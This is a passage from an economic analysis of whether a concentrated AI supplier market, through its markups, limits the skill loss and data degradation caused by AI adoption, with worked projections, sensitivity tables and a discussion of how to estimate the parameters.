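If AI sells at cost, firms stop using it for enquiries only when they bear more than 80 percent of the harm (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1). A markup of 1.2 raises AI's price for enquiries to 0.96 and lowers that threshold to 16 percent. If all the harm falls within the industry that uses AI, the share that firms bear equals the industry's HHI. Five equal firms, with an HHI of 0.20, would then leave enquiries to people at the higher price but use AI at the lower one. Ten equal firms would use AI at either price. Concentration among suppliers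 and concentration among users can therefore combine to prevent a harmful use that neither would prevent alone.

A projection should report the risk of catastrophe separately, because including it in this sum would overwhelm everything else. In Jones's figures, a person's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, so a change of 0.01 percentage points in the yearly hazard of extinction is worth 1.8 percent of consumption, about as much as AI saves on enquiries. Nobody can estimate the hazard that precisely. If fewer suppliers also meant fewer developers racing each other, as in Gan's model, that effect alone could decide the comparison.

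### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. Net gains are percentages of labour cost, calculated with f = 0.3. The last column gives the value of f above which the concentrated market does better.

| Assumption | Competitive market | Concentrated market | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.29 |
| Skill falls half as far | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.57 |
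| Giving AI the first 10% of work costs no skill | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| AI's work also suffers when users lose skill | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| AI answers enquiries at 0.9 of the human cost | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| AI answers enquiries at 0.7 of the human cost | 2.2 | 2.2 | None |
| AI is unavailable 1% of the time | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| AI does 10 cents of harm per dollar of work | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.14 |

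How skill loss varies with AI use matters as much as its size. In an extension of *The AI Skill Trap*, Cai assumes that moderate AI users learn faster than people who work without AI. Heavy users still lose skill, and some remain permanently dependent on AI. If the first 10 percent of delegation causes no skill loss, the concentrated market has no skill loss.

People may also need their skill to get good work out of AI. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* points out that noticing an AI's mistakes takes expertise that productivity studies mostly leave out. If a 20 percent loss of skill also makes AI-assisted work worse, the whole gain in the competitive market disappears when f is 0.3.

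When AI can answer enquiries at 0.7 of the human cost, firms adopt it even with the markup, because the price is only 0.91. The two markets then lose the same amount of skill and differ only in who gets the money. In the starting example, AI is priced at 1.04, so its price has to fall by only 4 percent before firms use it for enquiries. If AI's cost falls by 10 percent a year, that takes less than five months. A markup can keep protecting skill only if, as AI gets cheaper, there are always new tasks that it could do for less than the human cost but that the markup makes too expensive to automate.

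If using AI teaches people something, f is negative. This may have happened with the senior patent lawyers who were better at correcting a flawed application after three months with AI. When f is −0.1, the competitive market gains 7.6 percent and the concentrated market gains 4.9 percent.

### Cai's model of AI and data quality

A markup can also work as an accidental tax when the harm is to data instead of skill. Cai's earlier paper, *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), leaves out workers' skill and focuses on the records AI learns from. In the model, each firm uses either a person or AI to judge changing conditions, such as what customers want. As in *The AI Skill Trap*, AI's decisions add less new information to the records than people's do.

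Cai measured the difference using experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained image generators on their own output. A standard measure of the gap between generated and real images rose by 300 to over 700 percent. Cai chose the 300 percent figure, which implies that the new information AI produces is 8 percent as precise as a person's. AI also gives this information little weight compared with the historical records. Under the paper's formulas, one AI decision therefore improves the records about 1 percent as much as one human decision.

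When AI suddenly becomes cheap in the model, nearly all firms adopt it. The records then get worse, AI becomes less useful, and its share of production settles at 70 to 75 percent.

If suppliers sell AI at cost, firms use too much of it because they ignore this damage, and a tax would make society better off. A tax is still needed when there are three suppliers that consider only their current profit. A single supplier that plans ahead charges a monopoly markup, then raises its price further because better records will attract more customers later. Together, the markup and the further increase reduce AI use below the best level, so the government should subsidise AI, by about 11 percent of its price at first and 3 percent in the long run. If both the supplier and the government are less patient, the subsidy starts at 15.5 percent.

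The worked projection shows the same reversal. When f is below 0.29, the markup of 1.3 prevents a worthwhile use of AI, and a subsidy of about 4 percent would bring the price for enquiries down to the human cost. When f is above 0.29, a tax is warranted if AI is sold at cost.

However, a far-sighted monopolist has more reason to protect the records than its customers' skills. In Cai's model, a supplier loses future sales when the records get worse, so it has its own reason to limit AI use. But a supplier doesn't lose sales when its customers forget how to work without AI, and may be able to charge them more.

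The comparison between three suppliers and one also changes both the number of suppliers and their foresight, because the three are short-sighted and the one plans ahead. Three far-sighted suppliers would each have some reason to protect the records, so they might need a smaller tax or none.

The 8 percent figure affects the size of the damage more than its direction. Cai's main calculation assumes that firms have no useful public information about current conditions. Under the paper's formula, AI use then always makes the records worse, however good AI's new information is. In an appendix, Cai reports that the results change little with other values once the model is refitted. Cai also warns that 8 percent comes from image generation and may be much too low for work such as predicting protein structures, or for newer reasoning models. Where AI improves the records, a subsidy would be warranted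 even in a competitive market.

### Estimating the parameters

To replace the assumed numbers with estimates, researchers would need data that firms mostly keep private or nobody collects.

| Parameter | How to estimate it | What is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| AI's cost relative to a person's | Compare the full cost of a finished task | Firms' spending on installing AI and checking its work |
| Supplier's markup | Divide the price by the cost of one more request | Serving costs kept separate from research and training |
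| Skill loss and carry-over (f) | Vary how much work people give to AI, then test them unaided on other work | Any such trial lasting a year or more |
| Cost of withdrawal | Study outages and hold exercises without AI | Records of how much work stopped and for how long |
| Internalised share | Multiply the industry's HHI by the part of the harm that returns to it | Harm to people who never complain or sue |

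Company accounts give only a rough idea of the markup. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. The ratio of revenue to computing spending was 2.08, up from about 0.7 at the end of 2025. According to Sacra, an investor research site, the ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power.

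The spending in this ratio covers more than serving customers, so the ratio isn't a markup. If customers' requests used 60 percent of the computing in the second quarter, revenue was about 3.5 times the cost of serving those requests. Palazzolo gives an 85 percent margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that margin is the share of revenue left after serving costs, the markup is higher still, at 6.7.

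A markup of even 2 would stop all adoption in the worked example, which assumes the supplier's fee is the whole cost of using AI. Firms also pay their own staff to install it and check its work. Suppose AI's cost of 0.8 for enquiries consists of 0.5 for the firm's staff and 0.3 for the supplier's computing. A markup of 1.3 then raises the total only to 0.89, and firms still adopt AI. The markup would have to reach 1.67 to stop them. A projection therefore needs an estimate of the supplier's fee as a share of AI's total cost.

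Experiments measure time savings better than they measure adoption. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Imas argues that trials that give everyone AI don't show who would choose to use it, how much, or how well. Suppose AI saves half a firm's workers 40 percent of their time and the others nothing. A trial that gives everyone AI would find an average saving of 20 percent. If only the first half would choose to use AI, multiplying that 20 percent by an adoption rate of 50 percent gives 10 percent, which is half the true saving. To avoid this error, researchers could observe who adopts AI when its price changes in some places before others.

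Measuring f requires a large trial. If people give AI a fifth of their work, their unaided performance on other tasks falls by 4 percent when f is 0.2 and by 8 percent when f is 0.4. If the standard deviation of individual scores is 20 percent of the average, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level. The patent lawyers' trial had 133 people in total.

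Researchers can't infer skill loss from falling output alone. Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that measured productivity often falls when firms first adopt a major technology, because they divert resources to reorganising and learning. Researchers could mistake this temporary dip for lost skill. They could also miss a gain from the kind of knowledge that *Canaries in the Gold Mine* describes. If such knowledge raised output by 2 percent of labour cost in the competitive market, it would cancel the skill loss at an f of 0.125. Testing workers without AI would separate their own skills from what the firm has learned.

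Singh and colleagues report that some institutions already have a basis for such tests, because they require people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. Repeating the exercise every year would show how skill changes afterwards. Singh and colleagues also cite a survey of business leaders' opinions, which can't be used to calculate a rate of skill loss. About half of the leaders said they already saw deskilling, and more than 60 percent expected a real threat within three to five years.

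### Counting the same loss twice

Measured savings from AI may already include some of the skill loss, depending on when and how someone measured them. Subtracting the full loss would then count that part twice. A two-week trial ends before skill has changed much. But suppose a firm in the competitive economy compares its output a year after adoption with its output before. With f at 0.3, about a quarter of the eventual skill loss has already happened, and the firm finds a gain of 4.8 percent instead of 6. If a modeller then subtracts the full long-run loss, also 4.8 percent, the estimated gain is zero, although the actual long-run gain is 1.2 percent.

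A longer study can still miss part of the loss if it compares AI users with colleagues who used to learn from them. A modeller should therefore record when each study took place and what it used for comparison, and subtract only the losses the study missed.

The other terms can overlap too. The supplier's $1.80 is a cost to users and income to the supplier, so it should cancel in the total unless the money goes abroad. The lost output already includes the lower wages of people who have lost skill. The cost of withdrawal should include only the work that AI was doing, because the projection already subtracts the reduced quality of people's other work.

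### Markets that change along the way

Another objection is that concentration isn't fixed, because developers that sell AI at cost can't recover what they spent on training. Suppose each developer spends 0.5 percent of the economy's labour cost on training, so three spend 1.5 percent in total. The net gains become 4.5 − 16f with three developers and 3.5 − 9f with one, so the concentrated market does better once f exceeds 0.14. The three could cover their costs with a markup of 1.11, which is too low to change what firms adopt, but the advantage of competition still shrinks if every competitor pays to train a similar model.

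The order of events matters even more. Suppose AI is cheap at first, firms use it for both paperwork and enquiries, and the suppliers then merge and raise the markup to 1.3. AI now costs 1.04 for enquiries, but people have lost a fifth of their skill and would cost 1.25 to do the same work. Firms therefore keep using AI, as in the models where a period of low prices leads to lock-in.

With f at 0.3, users lose $3.00, compared with $0.50 if the market had been concentrated from the start, because they lose as much skill as in the competitive market but pay the concentrated market's prices. The total gain is still $1.20, because the supplier now makes $4.20. A projection that reported only the total, or only the final markup, would not show how much users lose. The projection therefore has to update skill each year, along with prices and adoption. Competition authorities also have more reason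 to examine a merger after people have stopped practising than before.

### How much precision the numbers can bear

Assumptions about AI can become part of official forecasts. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for Congress, adjusted its baseline for AI's future effect on productivity for the first time. But *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that recent productivity growth seems to come less from AI than from firms letting go of workers they no longer needed.

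The worked projection would be even less suitable for a budget. If f is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.6, the average gain is 1.2 percent in the competitive market and 1.3 percent in the concentrated one. This difference is small compared with the ranges, which run from −3.6 to 6 percent in the competitive market and from −1.4 to 4 percent in the concentrated one. The concentrated market does better in 52 percent of cases. A break-even value is more useful here than an average because readers can compare it with evidence about f as it becomes available.

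The same calculation gives the value of better evidence about f. A government that knew f could choose the better market each time, for example by taxing AI for enquiries only when f was above 0.29. The average gain would rise from 1.3 to 1.8 percent. In an economy with labour costs of $10 trillion, the increase is worth about $48 billion a year, far more than even a very large trial would cost.
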